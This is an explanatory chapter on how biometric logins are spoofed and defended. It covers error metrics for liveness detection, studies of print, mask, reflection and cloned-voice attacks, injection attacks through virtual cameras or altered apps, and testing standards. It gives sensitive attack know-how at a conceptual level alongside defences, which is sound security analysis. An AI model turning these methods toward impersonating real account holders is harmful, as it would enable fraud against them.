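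Attackers have the strongest reason to target banks and other services that let people log in remotely by face or voice, especially if no other check is required. A successful attack can be worth a lot of money, the fake sample only has to pass the check, and failed attempts carry little risk. The attacker can also use the same method against many customers. This makes such a login a better target than most other AI models, though an assistant that can spend its owner's money may be just as good a target.

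Remote account opening has most of these features, and the official evidence of actual fraud is strongest there. It attracts attackers partly because its document checks are weak, which a better biometric would not fix.

Phones are attractive targets for people who can get hold of them and want what is on them, but much less so for distant criminals. A staffed border gate may protect something very valuable, but an impostor has to get past the officers as well as the biometric comparator. At an amusement park entrance, an attacker with a perfect copy of a visitor's fingerprint gains only a day's admission.

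A bank can also make its login less attractive to attackers without improving the comparator. It can store a secret key on each customer's phone and use the customer's face only to unlock that key. An attacker with pictures of 10,000 customers would then also need each customer's phone, or a way to extract the key from it.

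## How often copies are accepted, and how they are detected

Whether attacking a bank login is profitable depends largely on how often the system accepts a copy of the customer's face. The bank example used a rate of 2%. In experiments, the rate has ranged from zero to about 95%, depending mainly on whether anything besides the comparator checks the copy.

A more accurate comparator does not help, just as it does not help against the printed photograph held up to Anna's phone, because it is meant to give high scores to anything that looks like her.

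### Genuine users, strangers and copies

Developers traditionally tested comparators on genuine users and zero-effort impostors. *Biometrics Evaluation under Spoofing Attacks* (Chingovska, Anjos and Marcel, 2014) treated spoofs as a third kind of input with its own error rate.

Researchers tested four face verification systems that were among the best of their time. The test videos came from Replay-Attack, a collection that shows 50 people in genuine login attempts and in attacks with printed photographs or with photographs and videos on a screen. The researchers set each system's threshold as developers usually do, using only genuine users and strangers, and then measured how many spoofs scored above it.

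| System | Strangers accepted | Genuine users rejected | Spoofs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMM | 0.05% | 0.24% | 91.5% |
| LGBPHS | 1.47% | 2.13% | 88.5% |
| GJet | 0.28% | 0.24% | 95.0% |
| ISV | 0.00% | 0.17% | 92.6% |

ISV made the fewest errors on real people and accepted no strangers, yet it accepted more than 90% of spoofs. LGBPHS made the most errors on real people and accepted slightly fewer spoofs than the others. Four systems are too few to show that accuracy makes a comparator more vulnerable, but it did not protect these systems from spoofing.

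A stricter threshold helps only if the copies are imperfect. Chingovska and colleagues sort attacks by where their scores fall:

- **Insufficient:** no higher than the scores of strangers
- **Sub-optimal:** between those of strangers and genuine users
- **Optimal:** in the same range as those of genuine users
- **Super-optimal:** mostly above those of genuine users

A higher threshold can keep out sub-optimal copies while rejecting few additional genuine users. It rejects optimal copies only about as often as it rejects genuine users, and with super-optimal copies, which score higher than the original, it would lock Anna out before it stopped the attacker. For example, a sharp print of a picture much like Anna's enrolment photo could well outscore Anna herself in bad light. The attacks in Replay-Attack ranged from sub-optimal to optimal.

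### Measuring the comparator and the detector together

Presentation attack detection (PAD), the separate check for a live person, can make two kinds of error:

- **Attack presentation classification error rate (APCER):** the share of attacks that it mistakes for live people
- **Bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER):** the share of live people that it mistakes for attacks

Older papers use other names for these two error rates. *Biometrics systems under spoofing attack* (Hadid, Evans and colleagues, 2015) calls them the false living rate and the false fake rate.

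Neither rate shows how often an attacker gets in as Anna, because a copy that passes as live must also match her template. The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) measures this. It is the share of presentation attacks that the whole system accepts as the victim, with comparator and PAD both running. If the two components make their mistakes independently, then:

- IAPAR = share of copies that the comparator accepts × APCER
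- Share of genuine users rejected = 1 − (1 − FNMR) × (1 − BPCER)

Suppose the comparator accepts 92% of copies and the detector misses 7.6% of them. Multiplying these rates gives an IAPAR of about 7%. If the false non-match rate (FNMR) is 1% and the BPCER is 3%, the system turns Anna away in about 4% of her attempts, four times as often as without the detector. But the mistakes are probably not independent. A blurred print is likely to fail both checks and a sharp one may pass both, in which case the real IAPAR is higher than the product.

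APCER and BPCER, like the comparator's two error rates, only make sense together. Hadid and colleagues also ask testers to measure the complete system four times, with and without spoofs and with and without the detector. The measurement with the detector but without spoofs shows how much the detector inconveniences users in ordinary use.

Designers can merge the similarity score and the liveness score into one number, or they can run the two checks one after the other and reject any sample that fails either. Hadid and colleagues prefer separate checks in practice because they make it clear when the system has detected an attack. Merging can also let a good copy through, because its very high similarity score may make up for a doubtful liveness score.

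Chingovska and colleagues nevertheless got good results by combining each of their four comparators with three detectors. One detector examines texture, one examines how texture changes over time, and one checks whether the face and background move together, as they do when someone waves a photograph. The share of spoofs accepted fell from around 90% to at most 6%. They also found that when almost no attempts were spoofs, a comparator alone made fewer errors overall, because the detector then mostly caused false rejections.

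### How a few spoofs change the false acceptance rate

To compare systems that face both strangers and spoofs, Chingovska and colleagues take a weighted average of the two acceptance rates. In the terms used here:

- False acceptance = *ω* × IAPAR + (1 − *ω*) × FMR

The weight *ω* is the share of impostor attempts that are spoofs. It can also express how much worse a spoof is than an ordinary false match. Suppose a system has a false match rate (FMR) of 0.0001 and an IAPAR of 0.07. If 1% of impostor attempts are spoofs and the rest involve no effort to look like the victim, the weighted average is 0.01 × 0.07 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 0.0008, which is eight times the FMR.

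| Spoofs among impostor attempts | False acceptance | Compared with the FMR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001 | 1 time |
| 0.1% | 0.00017 | 1.7 times |
| 1% | 0.0008 | 8 times |
| 10% | 0.0071 | 71 times |
| All | 0.07 | 700 times |

Spoofs cause half of all false acceptances once they make up about one in 700 impostor attempts. If they make up 1% of attempts, cutting the comparator's FMR to a tenth would reduce false acceptances by only 11%, while halving the IAPAR would reduce them by 44%.

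Nobody knows *ω* before a system goes into use. Chingovska and colleagues expect it to be low at a supervised airport gate and much higher on a portable device, so they recommend calculating the result for its whole range. A second weight, *β*, sets the balance between letting impostors in and turning genuine users away:

- Weighted error = *β* × false acceptance + (1 − *β*) × share of genuine users rejected

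They choose the threshold with both weights in mind, using data separate from the final test data. This changed the ranking of their four comparators. ISV was best when spoofs were very rare, but GJet did better when they were more common, even though it had accepted the most spoofs at the usual threshold. A buyer who compares products only by their errors on strangers could therefore choose the wrong one.

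The weighted average describes all the impostors a bank encounters. The 7% acceptance rate applies to someone who already has a copy of Anna's face. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 30% in five attempts (1 − 0.93⁵) and about 52% in ten (1 − 0.93¹⁰).

Real attempts are not independent, because the same print in front of the same camera tends to get the same result each time. In the extreme case, 7% of copies always work and the rest never do, so ten attempts with one copy have the same 7% chance of success as a single attempt.

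But an attacker who learns from failures can do much better than 52%. An IAPAR is usually an average over several kinds of copy. If nine kinds succeed 2% of the time and a tenth succeeds 52% of the time, the average is still 7%. An attacker who discovers the tenth kind, perhaps by practising on their own phone, would have about a 99.9% chance of getting in within ten independent attempts. The average FMR hid the strongest wolf in the same way.

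### Whether a second biometric helps

One defence against spoofing is to require two biometrics, such as a face and a fingerprint, on the assumption that an attacker must then copy both. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) tested this assumption in a simulation in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*.

The researchers used similarity scores that NIST had collected from 517 people, with a face score and a fingerprint score for each comparison. The simulated system combined the two with a likelihood ratio, a common method that measures how much more common a pair of scores is among genuine users than among impostors. To simulate a spoof, the researchers took an impostor's pair of scores and replaced one of them with a score from the genuine user. This represented an attacker with a perfect copy of one trait and no copy of the other.

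At the chosen threshold, the system accepted 90% of genuine users and 0.1% of ordinary impostors. Impostors got in 10% of the time with a perfect copy of the victim's face, and about 70% of the time with a perfect copy of the victim's fingerprint and their own face.

One copy can be enough because of how the system combines the scores. For each score, it calculates a ratio of how typical the score is of the genuine user to how typical it is of an impostor. It then multiplies the two ratios, treating the scores as independent. In an invented example, the system accepts anyone whose combined ratio is at least 100. A copy of Anna's fingerprint gets a score 10,000 times as typical of Anna as of an impostor, and the attacker's own face gets a score 20 times as typical of an impostor as of Anna. The combined ratio is 10,000 ÷ 20 = 500, so the attacker gets in. Copying the fingerprint was more effective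 in the simulation than copying the face, probably because the fingerprint scores separated people better and so had more influence on the decision.

The design could instead require each score to pass its own threshold. An attacker with only a fingerprint copy would still have to pass the face comparison, with no better chance than any other stranger. But Anna would also have to pass both checks, and if each rejected her 3% of the time, she would fail about 6% of her attempts. Two biometrics can therefore add security against spoofing, but a rule that lets a high score on one make up for a low score on the other loses much of that security.

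Biggio and colleagues concede that assuming perfect copies may be too pessimistic. Their system also had no presentation attack detection (PAD), so the 70% is closer to a worst case for this design than to an estimate for a product. Still, the simulation shows that a system with two biometrics is not automatically harder to spoof than a system with one.

The same paper contains a similar warning about spam filters. Eight filters performed almost equally well on ordinary mail. The researchers then simulated a spammer who changed words in each message. After 30 to 50 changes, depending on the filter, every spam message got through. One filter kept blocking spam clearly longer than the rest, but the ordinary test results would not have identified it.

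### The signs that a detector looks for

A PAD system cannot observe life directly, so it measures signs that usually accompany a live person or a copy. Detectors use several of these signs, alone or together.

| Sign | What the detector measures | Copies that may still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Texture and image quality | Fine surface patterns, blur, reflections, distorted colours | Sharper prints and screens |
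| Depth | The shape of the face | Masks |
| Infrared and heat | How the surface reflects infrared light or gives off warmth | Materials that behave like skin |
| Pulse | Slight changes in skin colour with each heartbeat | Thin coverings that let the signal through |
| Movement | Blinking, moving lips, a face that moves separately from the background | Videos of the victim |
| Challenge and response | Whether the person does or says what the system has just asked for | Copies that can react |

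Ramachandra, Vetrekar and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Representation Learning for Face Presentation Attack Detection under Smart Glass Capture*, describe how researchers moved from hand-designed measures of texture, image quality and motion to neural networks that learn the differences between real and fake faces from examples. Some of these networks combine ordinary colour images with depth and heat data. The extra sensors make spoofing harder, but they note that cost and complexity often rule such sensors out, so most practical systems rely on an ordinary camera.

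In a challenge-and-response test, the system might prompt Anna to turn her head to the left or read out a newly generated sentence. Even a lifelike old video of her is unlikely to show the right movement at the right moment. The test takes longer than the other methods and annoys some users. It also depends on attackers being unable to produce a suitable copy within a few seconds, which was a safer assumption when they had only recordings.

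Detectors that look for different signs catch different copies, so combining them makes sense. Chingovska and colleagues found that their three detectors together did better than the best one alone. To fool the combination, an attacker needs a copy with several lifelike properties, such as a mask with both the shape of a face and the texture of skin.

Any learned detector is itself a classifier that faces an adversary. Its developers train it on live people and the copies they have thought of, but this training does not determine how it will treat anything else. *On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs* found the same gap in classifiers that recognize people. In *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models*, Otroshi Shahreza, Khan and colleagues (2026) write that detectors validated on one generation of attacks routinely do worse on the next. Live people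 also vary, and a detector may mistake an unfamiliar camera or unusual lighting for a sign of an attack.

### Unfamiliar cameras and places

Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues investigated whether foundation models, large models that developers train on general data and then adapt to particular tasks, could solve this problem. A model trained on millions of varied photographs might recognise a printed face even when none of its training images came from the camera in use.

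The team used four public collections of live faces and attacks, mostly prints and screens. They measured each detector's error as the mean of APCER and BPCER, so guessing gives 50%. They trained a detector on one collection, then tested it on other people from that collection and on the remaining three, which other groups had recorded with different cameras and lighting.

The simplest approach, which needed no training, was to ask a multimodal language model (one that accepts images as well as text) to rate how likely the face in each picture was to be real. Of 16 such models, the best had an average error of 31.1%, and several did no better than guessing. One of the better models had an error of 9.2% on one collection of pictures but 47.3% on another.

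Training helped a great deal, but much less on unfamiliar collections. The table compares one of the better untrained models, two adapted models and two earlier specialised detectors.

| Detector | Error on the same collection | Error on other collections |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without training (InternVL3-8B) | 31.3% | 33.4% |
| Language model trained for PAD (PADLLM) | 13.6% | 17.2% |
| Adapted image encoder (LLaVA-NeXT-7B-ViT) | 0.4% | 19.8% |
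| Earlier detector (FLIP-MCL) | 0.7% | 22.9% |
| Earlier detector (DeepPixBiS) | 3.4% | 43.1% |

The adapted image encoder, the part of the model that turns a picture into numbers, was almost perfect on the collection it was trained on and wrong about one time in five on the others. PADLLM did a little better on unfamiliar collections but made many more errors on familiar ones. Both improved on the earlier detectors, but they would still protect a bank poorly if its customers used cameras the developers hadn't tested.

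The researchers compared 30 encoders and found practically no relation between model size and error after adaptation. The best encoder before adaptation, which has 5.5 billion parameters, ranked 26th afterward. In some cases, the choice of training data mattered more. LLaVA-NeXT's encoder had an average error of 3.5% over all four collections after training on Replay-Attack, but 21.4% after training on another collection.

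These failures occurred with familiar attacks. All four collections show people holding up pictures or screens, so the detectors mainly had to cope with new cameras, rooms and versions of the same tricks. The results also cast doubt on the 6% that Chingovska and colleagues reported in 2014, because they developed and tested their combined systems only on Replay-Attack. Those systems would probably have accepted more spoofs from other collections.

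Ramachandra and colleagues kept the same camera but changed the setting to an imagined border check, where an officer wearing camera glasses checks travellers for masks. They used smart glasses to film 50 people seated in cars and walking toward the wearer indoors and outdoors. Fifteen other people wore four custom-made silicone masks with wigs and hoodies. In each test, the researchers trained a detector on two masks, used a third to set the threshold so that it missed 1% of attacks, and tested it on the fourth. The table gives the results for their own method, which did best overall.

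| Trained on | Tested on | Masks missed | Live people rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Cars | 0.23% | 0% |
| Walking people | Walking people | 5.16% | 24.71% |
| Cars | Walking people | 20.52% | 1.99% |
| Walking people | Cars | 0.04% | 38.37% |

The test mask was new to the detector each time, so the change from cars to walking people must account for much of the jump from 0.23% to 20.52%. Six other methods missed between 22% and 100% of the masks after the same change. When the change was reversed, the detector missed hardly any masks but rejected more than a third of live people. An unfamiliar setting can therefore make a detector too lenient or too strict, and the operator cannot tell from the threshold which will happen.

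The figures are very uncertain because there were only three runs, each testing one mask. The 95% confidence interval for the 20.52% figure runs from 7% to 46%, and the interval for the 38.37% figure runs from almost 0 to almost 100%. The differences between similar methods in this study therefore mean little.

### A new attack from an old illusion

Biggio and colleagues advise designers to simulate likely attacks before releasing a system instead of waiting for attackers to reveal them. Designers can simulate only attacks that somebody has imagined. In *Ghost Attack*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) presented an attack that they believe earlier researchers had overlooked.

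The attack relies on Pepper's ghost, a 19th-century theatre illusion in which a pane of glass reflects the image of a hidden actor onto the stage. Here the glass stands between the camera and the attacker and reflects a picture of the victim, so the camera records a blend of the two faces. The attacker needs no access to the recognition system. Most of the blend could come from a real, moving face, so it might pass a detector that would reject a flat photograph.

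Fitzsimmons and Czajka recorded the attack with 100 pairs of faces and tested it on three detectors, which they set to reject 1% of live people. The detectors classified 80%, 88% and 96% of the frames with the stronger versions of the reflection as live.

The researchers filmed a photograph on a laptop screen instead of a live attacker, which they considered easier to reproduce. Without any reflection, the detectors passed 90% to 95% of these screen images. The researchers take this as evidence that the screen was a fair substitute for a living person. But detecting faces on screens is one of the main tasks of presentation attack detection (PAD), so the high pass rate may instead mean that these detectors hardly worked. Two of the three passed fewer frames with the reflection than without it.

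The second reading fits the other evidence, since one of the three detectors, DeepPixBiS, had an error of 43.1% on unfamiliar collections in the tests by Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues. The experiment gives good reason to distrust these detectors, but it does not show how well the illusion would work with a real face against a better detector.

The attack was also much less successful at impersonating a chosen person. At an FMR of 1%, which is a hundred times the rate used in the PIN comparison, the five comparators matched the intended victim in between 0% and 7.3% of frames. At an FMR of 5%, the highest share was 9.3%. The paper reports an IAPAR of up to 32.75%, but this includes frames that matched some third person. For the comparator with that figure, 25.34% of frames matched somebody else and only 6.73% matched the victim. A match with a random third person would not open Anna's phone,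 though it might open an office door that admits any employee.

Fitzsimmons and Czajka also seem to have calculated these rates over all frames, including those that a detector would have rejected. If so, the share that passes both checks would be even lower. But a system usually checks more than one frame per login. With a threshold at an FMR of 1%, one comparator accepted only 7.3% of frames, but in 27 of the 100 videos it accepted at least one frame. A system that unlocks as soon as one frame matches gives the attacker many attempts within a few seconds.

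### Government tests of commercial systems

University researchers mostly test detectors that anyone can download, and commercial ones may be better. The US Department of Homeland Security tested commercial products in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), which covered the steps of proving one's identity from home. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, the products varied widely in performance, and presentation attack detection performed better than document checking but far worse than face matching.

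Other reports suggest a large gap between the pass rates in the matching and PAD phases, although the requirements differed. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reported that 10 of 16 systems met all the minimum requirements in the matching phase. Paravision (2026), one of the vendors, announced that its product was the only passive system to meet all the minimum requirements in the PAD phase. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* counts 12 passive systems, which would make the pass rate one in 12.

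Passive systems analyze a picture without requiring the user to do anything, whereas active ones take part in the capture and may give instructions. In the DHS tests, passive systems processed samples the testers had already recorded, while active systems went through the complete capture with real users, according to *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), a press release from another vendor. This makes comparisons between the groups uneven, because a passive system could not prompt the user for a better picture.

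The vendors made such comparisons anyway. Identy.io announced that its active system was the only one of the 18 that accepted no attacks. Paravision announced that its passive system had outperformed the best active system in both security and user experience. The two claims contradict each other if "best" means the system that let the fewest attacks through. Biometric Update named a third company, Idemia, as the leader among the active systems, so Paravision may have meant Idemia's product. Identy.io's system may have done worse in another respect, such as how often it rejected live people.

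Rejecting live people was already a weakness in an earlier DHS test. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* reported that both passive and active PAD could be effective, but the BPCER needed improvement. Idemia said its system had caught every spoof, and ID R&D made the same claim about its own system, according to Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation*. DHS had replaced the vendors' names with aliases, so these claims rest on the companies' own announcements.

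Zero accepted attacks in a test is good evidence that a product stops the copies tested, but even 300 independent failed attempts would be compatible with a true acceptance rate of 1%. Testers also follow a fixed plan, while an attacker who has the product can keep changing the copy until one works, and may use a material that was not in the plan.

The commercial detectors still performed much better than the openly available ones. The best products can evidently stop known attacks under test conditions, and some do so without requiring any action from the user. A bank that buys an average product gets considerably less protection, and it can't tell from the word "liveness" in an advertisement how well a product works.

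### Fingerprints and voices

These recent tests don't cover fingerprints or voices, and their error rates don't apply to either, because different sensors record different signs of life. A fingerprint reader can measure the finger's temperature or look for a pulse, but it can't detect blinking. An attacker must also make an object with the right ridges, which takes more effort than showing a picture on a screen.

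Early attackers still got copies accepted. Chingovska and colleagues cite a 2002 study of "gummy" fingers, soft artificial fingers that carry a copy of someone's print. In 2009, researchers from Hanoi used photographs of users to fool the face logins of three laptop manufacturers. Hadid and colleagues mention a later demonstration in which the Chaos Computer Club, a German hacker association, fooled a popular smartphone's fingerprint reader with an artificial finger. These cases show that ordinary products once shipped with weak detectors or none, but they are too old to indicate how often current readers accept a cast.

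Voices are easier to copy than fingerprints, since a recording already contains most of what the comparator measures. Chingovska and colleagues point out that a spoofed signal doesn't have to be intelligible to a human as long as it has the right vocal characteristics. A person listening might therefore notice a spoof that the comparator accepts. People can also be deceived by a voice that a comparator would reject. The cloned voice that helped to deceive Fideuram's chairman was never compared with a template.

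Asking the caller to repeat a new phrase stops a simple recording, because an attacker is unlikely to have one of Anna saying exactly those words. Voice cloning weakens this defence, because a program that has learned from samples of her voice can generate sentences she never said, including the one the bank has just asked for. To stop a clone, the system has to detect that the speech is artificial.

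Such a detector can look for traces of the program that generated the speech or of the loudspeaker that played it. Traces of the program may change with every new cloning program, so a new one poses the same problem as an unfamiliar mask does for a face detector. There are no loudspeaker traces if the attacker sends the generated sound directly into the call.

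## Attacks that bypass the camera

A video file that an attacker sends straight into the system has none of the traces that a sensor picks up from a mask or a screen. Carta (2025), in *Injection attack*, gives this as the reason attackers began to bypass the camera. If an attacker instead plays a deepfake on a screen for the camera to film, the video loses quality and the best liveness checks easily recognise the screen.

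### What the image cannot show

A classifier, such as the program that files holiday pictures, takes its input as given. A bank that lets Anna log in by face has to know which camera the video came from, when the camera recorded it, and whether Anna meant it for this login. Any one of these can be wrong while the other two are right:

- A face-swapping program generates a video of Anna during the login. The video is new and made for this session, but no camera recorded her.
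- An attacker replays the video from Anna's login last week. A real camera recorded the real Anna, but at the wrong time.
- A fake website asks Anna for a face check and passes the video on to her bank while she is still looking at the camera. The camera and the time are right, but she meant the video for another site.

Suppose the bank has a perfect PAD system, which never classifies a copy as a live person. It might reject the first video because the face is artificial, but it should accept the other two because both show a live person in front of a real camera. The attacker would still get in, even though the system's error rate on presentation attacks would be zero.

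Even a perfect deepfake detector would miss some injection attacks. Filip Stiglic of the vendor Innovatrics, quoted in Biometric Update's *IAD procurement, testing and deployment criteria clarified by expert panel*, pointed out that attackers also inject genuine pictures of people they have secretly filmed or photographed.

### Where false data can enter

Chris Allgrove of Ingenium, a British testing laboratory, distinguishes three places where an attacker can inject false data, according to Biometric Update's *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes* (2026).

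| Place | What the attacker does | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Camera feed | Substitutes a program or device that imitates a camera | Unusual behaviour of the "camera" |
| App or device | Replaces the picture after a real camera has delivered it | Signs that someone has tampered with the app or the operating system |
| Connection to the server | Replaces the data that the app sends | A missing or invalid signature |

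Vendors disagree about how much of this path is their responsibility. Allgrove said some consider the data outside their scope once their app has processed it. A bank that buys from such a vendor has to protect the connection on its own.

Bypassing the camera is usually easier on a computer than on a phone. The ISO/IEC draft standard that builds on the CEN specification explains that a computer can run many programs that imitate a camera or intercept its data. On a phone, the attacker usually has to remove the manufacturer's restrictions first and know how to take apart a mobile app, although modified operating systems from the internet can save some of this work. Haider, in *Your liveness check passed. Was there ever a camera?*, notes that an app installed on a phone can usually check more about the device than a web page can.

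Unlocking a phone is much less exposed to these attacks than logging in through a browser. The camera, template and comparator are all in one device, and many phones run the comparison in protected hardware that ordinary apps can't reach. The picture never crosses the internet, so to inject a false one, an attacker would need Anna's own phone and a way into its protected part. With a browser login, the attacker chooses the computer, the browser and the camera, and the bank sees only the data it receives.

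Injection is also easier to repeat. In Biometric Update's *Fraud, evolved* (2026), Allgrove says that it probably takes more effort at first, but that attackers can then scale it up in a way they can't with masks and photographs. He mentions online communities that share methods, including one with 45,000 users. It is unclear how many attacks take place. Biometric Update's *Innovatrics biometric IAD certified by CLR Labs for High level protection* cites a market forecast of more than 300 million injection attacks in 2028, after annual growth of about 57%. At that rate, attacks through 2028 would total less than a billion, but Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* cites the same market report for a total of more than 4 billion.

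### What each defence proves

The most direct defence is a camera that signs its pictures. In outline, it would work like this:

1. The bank's server picks a random number *n* for this login and sends it to Anna's device.
2. The camera records a video *v* and uses a secret key *k*, which never leaves its chip, to compute a signature Sign*ₖ*(*v*, *n*).
3. The server uses the matching public key to check the signature, and checks that *n* is the number it sent.

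Changing a single pixel of *v* or signing with any key other than *k* would make the signature invalid. The random number shows that the signature is new. If the camera signed only *v*, last week's recording would still have a valid signature. The fake website could include the bank's number in its own request, so the device must also sign the address of the site Anna is visiting.

A signature doesn't show what was in front of the camera, so the bank also needs PAD. Few banks could require cameras that sign their output today. Biometric Update reports that experts at the European Association for Biometrics consider it technically possible for the camera's own software to do the signing, but unlikely to become mandatory soon, because many consumer cameras remain unprotected.

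Device attestation is a less direct alternative. A chip in the phone signs a statement that the phone is running an unmodified operating system and the bank's genuine app. The bank trusts this software to have taken the picture from the real camera. The other defences in the table rely on how the device or the video behaves.

| Defence | What it is evidence of | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
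| Signed pictures | A particular camera recorded this video for this login | A copy in front of the camera |
| Device attestation | The phone runs approved software | A copy in front of the camera, or an attack through a flaw in that software |
| Virtual camera detection | The source behaves like a physical camera | A better imitation, or false data that enters later |
| Motion-sensor check | Someone moved the phone as people do when they take a selfie | Injection on a phone that the attacker is holding |
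| Unpredictable challenge | The video responds to this session | A deepfake that responds in real time |

A challenge works better against prepared videos when it has more possible sequences. If the system asks people to turn their heads left then right, or right then left, one prepared video will fit half the time. With 100 equally likely sequences, it will fit 1% of the time. The ISO/IEC draft suggests using more than a hundred sequences, choosing one on the server and encrypting it in transit, so that the attacker can't learn or change it in advance.

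Adding more sequences doesn't help against a live face-swapping program, because the attacker turns their own head and the program puts Anna's face on it. Stephanie Schuckers, the director of CITeR, described a harder challenge at the conference where Allgrove spoke. The user's screen shows a series of random shapes, and the system checks whether their reflections appear in the user's eyes in the right order. The attacker can't predict the next shape, so a deepfake program would have to add each reflection after the shape appears. The protection lasts only as long as programs can't do this quickly and convincingly enough.

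Live face swaps vary in how well they match the person they imitate. Schuckers's laboratory tried one app whose output matched the intended person in every frame, and another whose output looked convincing at a glance but matched in none. Her group also found that most deepfakes in the public collections developers use for training did not match the person they were meant to imitate. A detector that does well on such a collection has mostly caught fakes that a comparator would have rejected anyway.

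### A test of virtual camera detection

In *Virtual camera detection* (2025), Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues at Verigram, a vendor in Kazakhstan, tried to recognise virtual cameras without looking at the picture. During a login, their web page asks the camera to change its picture height and frame rate several times. Some requests are ordinary and others absurd, such as a picture 11 or 10,001 pixels high. The page records what the browser reports, what actually arrives and how long each change takes.

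A physical camera takes time to adjust its hardware, whereas a virtual one only changes settings in a program and may report a change it hasn't made. In one pair of sessions on Linux, four of the six changes each took the real camera more than 50 times as long as the virtual camera's slowest change. The virtual camera also stopped changing its picture size after the fourth request.

The researchers collected 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attacks on phones and computers, and kept a fifth of them for the final test. They did not use the camera's name as a clue, because attackers can change it. In 2,078 of the attack sessions, they could not tell which program was involved. The table shows the results at three thresholds.

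| Virtual cameras missed | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 1% | 68.3% |
| 0.1% | 91.7% |

The paper describes the detector as highly accurate and says that it rejects few genuine users, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. If a bank received 10,000 genuine logins and ten injection attacks, the detector at its most lenient threshold would stop nine attacks and turn away 1,460 customers. The final test contained only about 560 attacks, and 0.1% of them is about half an attack, so the last row is not a proper measurement.

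Of the 234 sessions on Linux, 225 were attacks, compared with 1,066 of 24,135 on Android. Cameras respond differently on different operating systems, so part of the detector's success may come from recognising Linux rather than virtual cameras. If so, the detector would perform worse for a bank with many honest customers on Linux.

Kurmankhojayev and colleagues recommend using the detector at a lenient threshold, as one check among several, and report that training the detector on more data noticeably improved it. They acknowledge that an attacker could falsify the camera's responses, but think this would take more expertise and effort than it is worth. That is plausible for someone working alone, but less so if one expert writes a program to do it and shares it with 45,000 others.

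### A test of motion sensors

When someone takes a selfie, the phone's sensors record the movement as they raise the phone, hold it still and lower it. A virtual camera on a desktop computer produces no such movement. In *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks*, Rantahalvari, Silvén and colleagues (2026) examined whether the movement could help reveal attacks. Some of them work for Candour, a Finnish vendor whose app they adapted for the study.

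The researchers recorded 375 genuine selfies by 30 people, taking 50 sensor readings per second. All participants sat and used the same phone in a single session. The researchers trained their detectors only on genuine selfies, set the threshold to reject about 1% of them, and then tried three simulated attacks. In the first, the phone lay on a table or stood in a mount while another device showed it a face. In the second, someone held the phone and pointed it at another screen. In the third, the researchers shifted the moment of capture in genuine recordings by 1.5 to 3 seconds to imitate a video that does not match the phone's movements. The table compares two of the detectors.

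| | Recordings | QUANT with 3-NN | ROCKAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary phone accepted | 6 | 0% | 0% |
| Hand-held phone accepted | 11 | 18.2% | 63.6% |
| Shifted recording accepted | 18 | 77.8% | 67.8% |
| Genuine selfie rejected | 375 in all | 2.37% | 0% |

The first detector had the lowest overall acceptance rate, at 32%. This figure gives the three kinds of attack equal weight, although there were three times as many shifted recordings as stationary ones. If every recording is weighted equally, the rate is 46% (16 of 35). The detector caught all six attacks that used stationary phones, but this is also weak evidence, because a detector that missed nearly 40% of such attacks would still catch all six about one time in 20.

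None of the three was a real injection attack. Rantahalvari and colleagues exclude cases where an attacker holds a modified phone normally while its software replaces the camera picture, because the phone's motion would then be genuine. They propose the check only as additional evidence, though it requires no extra action from the user. Innovatrics says its product compares the phone's movement with the movement in the picture. This is a stricter test, because an injected video would have to shift and tilt just as the phone does to pass.

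The phone's motion can also help identify who is holding it. The best method had an equal error rate of 1.07% in telling the participants apart. At a threshold fixed beforehand, it rejected 1.4% of genuine attempts and accepted 7% of impostors, none of whom tried to imitate anyone. These figures come from one phone and one sitting, and people may hold a different phone differently, or the same phone differently while standing on a train.

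### What the injection standards test

Laboratories test presentation attack detection (PAD) by holding photographs, screens and masks up to a working camera. A product that doesn't check where its video comes from can therefore pass with a perfect score. A PAD system may catch a deepfake injected into the video stream, because some of the flaws it looks for are in the image itself, but these tests don't measure that.

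CEN published its specification for testing injection attack detection, CEN/TS 18099, in November 2024. It requires tests with genuine users as well as attacks, but does not cover the quality of the product's cryptography.

Carta, who edited the specification and runs a laboratory that tests products against it, says that testers search for weaknesses rather than measure error rates. They combine different false samples with different ways of injecting them. If an attack works once, they have identified a weakness, and if they can repeat it, they have shown that an attacker could exploit that weakness. They then rate how difficult the attack was.

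Under the ISO/IEC draft, testers rate an attack by awarding points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge and equipment it requires, and for how hard it is to get hold of the product and the victim's biometric. They score developing the attack and repeating it separately, then add the two scores. Suppose an expert needs 20 days to develop an attack with ordinary equipment and public information, which gives 6 + 5 = 11 points. A moderately skilled person can then repeat it in an afternoon, which adds 3 + 2 = 5. The total is 16 before any points for access, and the draft classes attacks with 10 to 19 points as basic.

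An evaluation at the "substantial" level uses at least ten kinds of false sample and two methods of injection, and takes 25 working days. The "high" level requires 15 kinds, three methods and at least 30 days. A successful attack doesn't count against the product if the testers rate it above the level of the evaluation, so a product can be certified at the substantial level even when the laboratory knows how to get past it.

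Several products have done very well in laboratory tests. CLR Labs, Carta's laboratory, certified an Innovatrics product at the high level after it missed no attacks and rejected 1.3% of genuine users. The certified version was for iPhones, but Allgrove says that most injection attacks take place on Android. According to Biometric Update's *Accredited testing lab options grow as IAD providers seek edge*, a product by Aware stopped 600 injection attacks in another laboratory's test and rejected none of 300 genuine attempts. Both products did far better than the virtual camera detector, probably in part because commercial products combine several checks. As with PAD tests, however, a perfect score is weak evidence that a product can stop methods the test didn't include.

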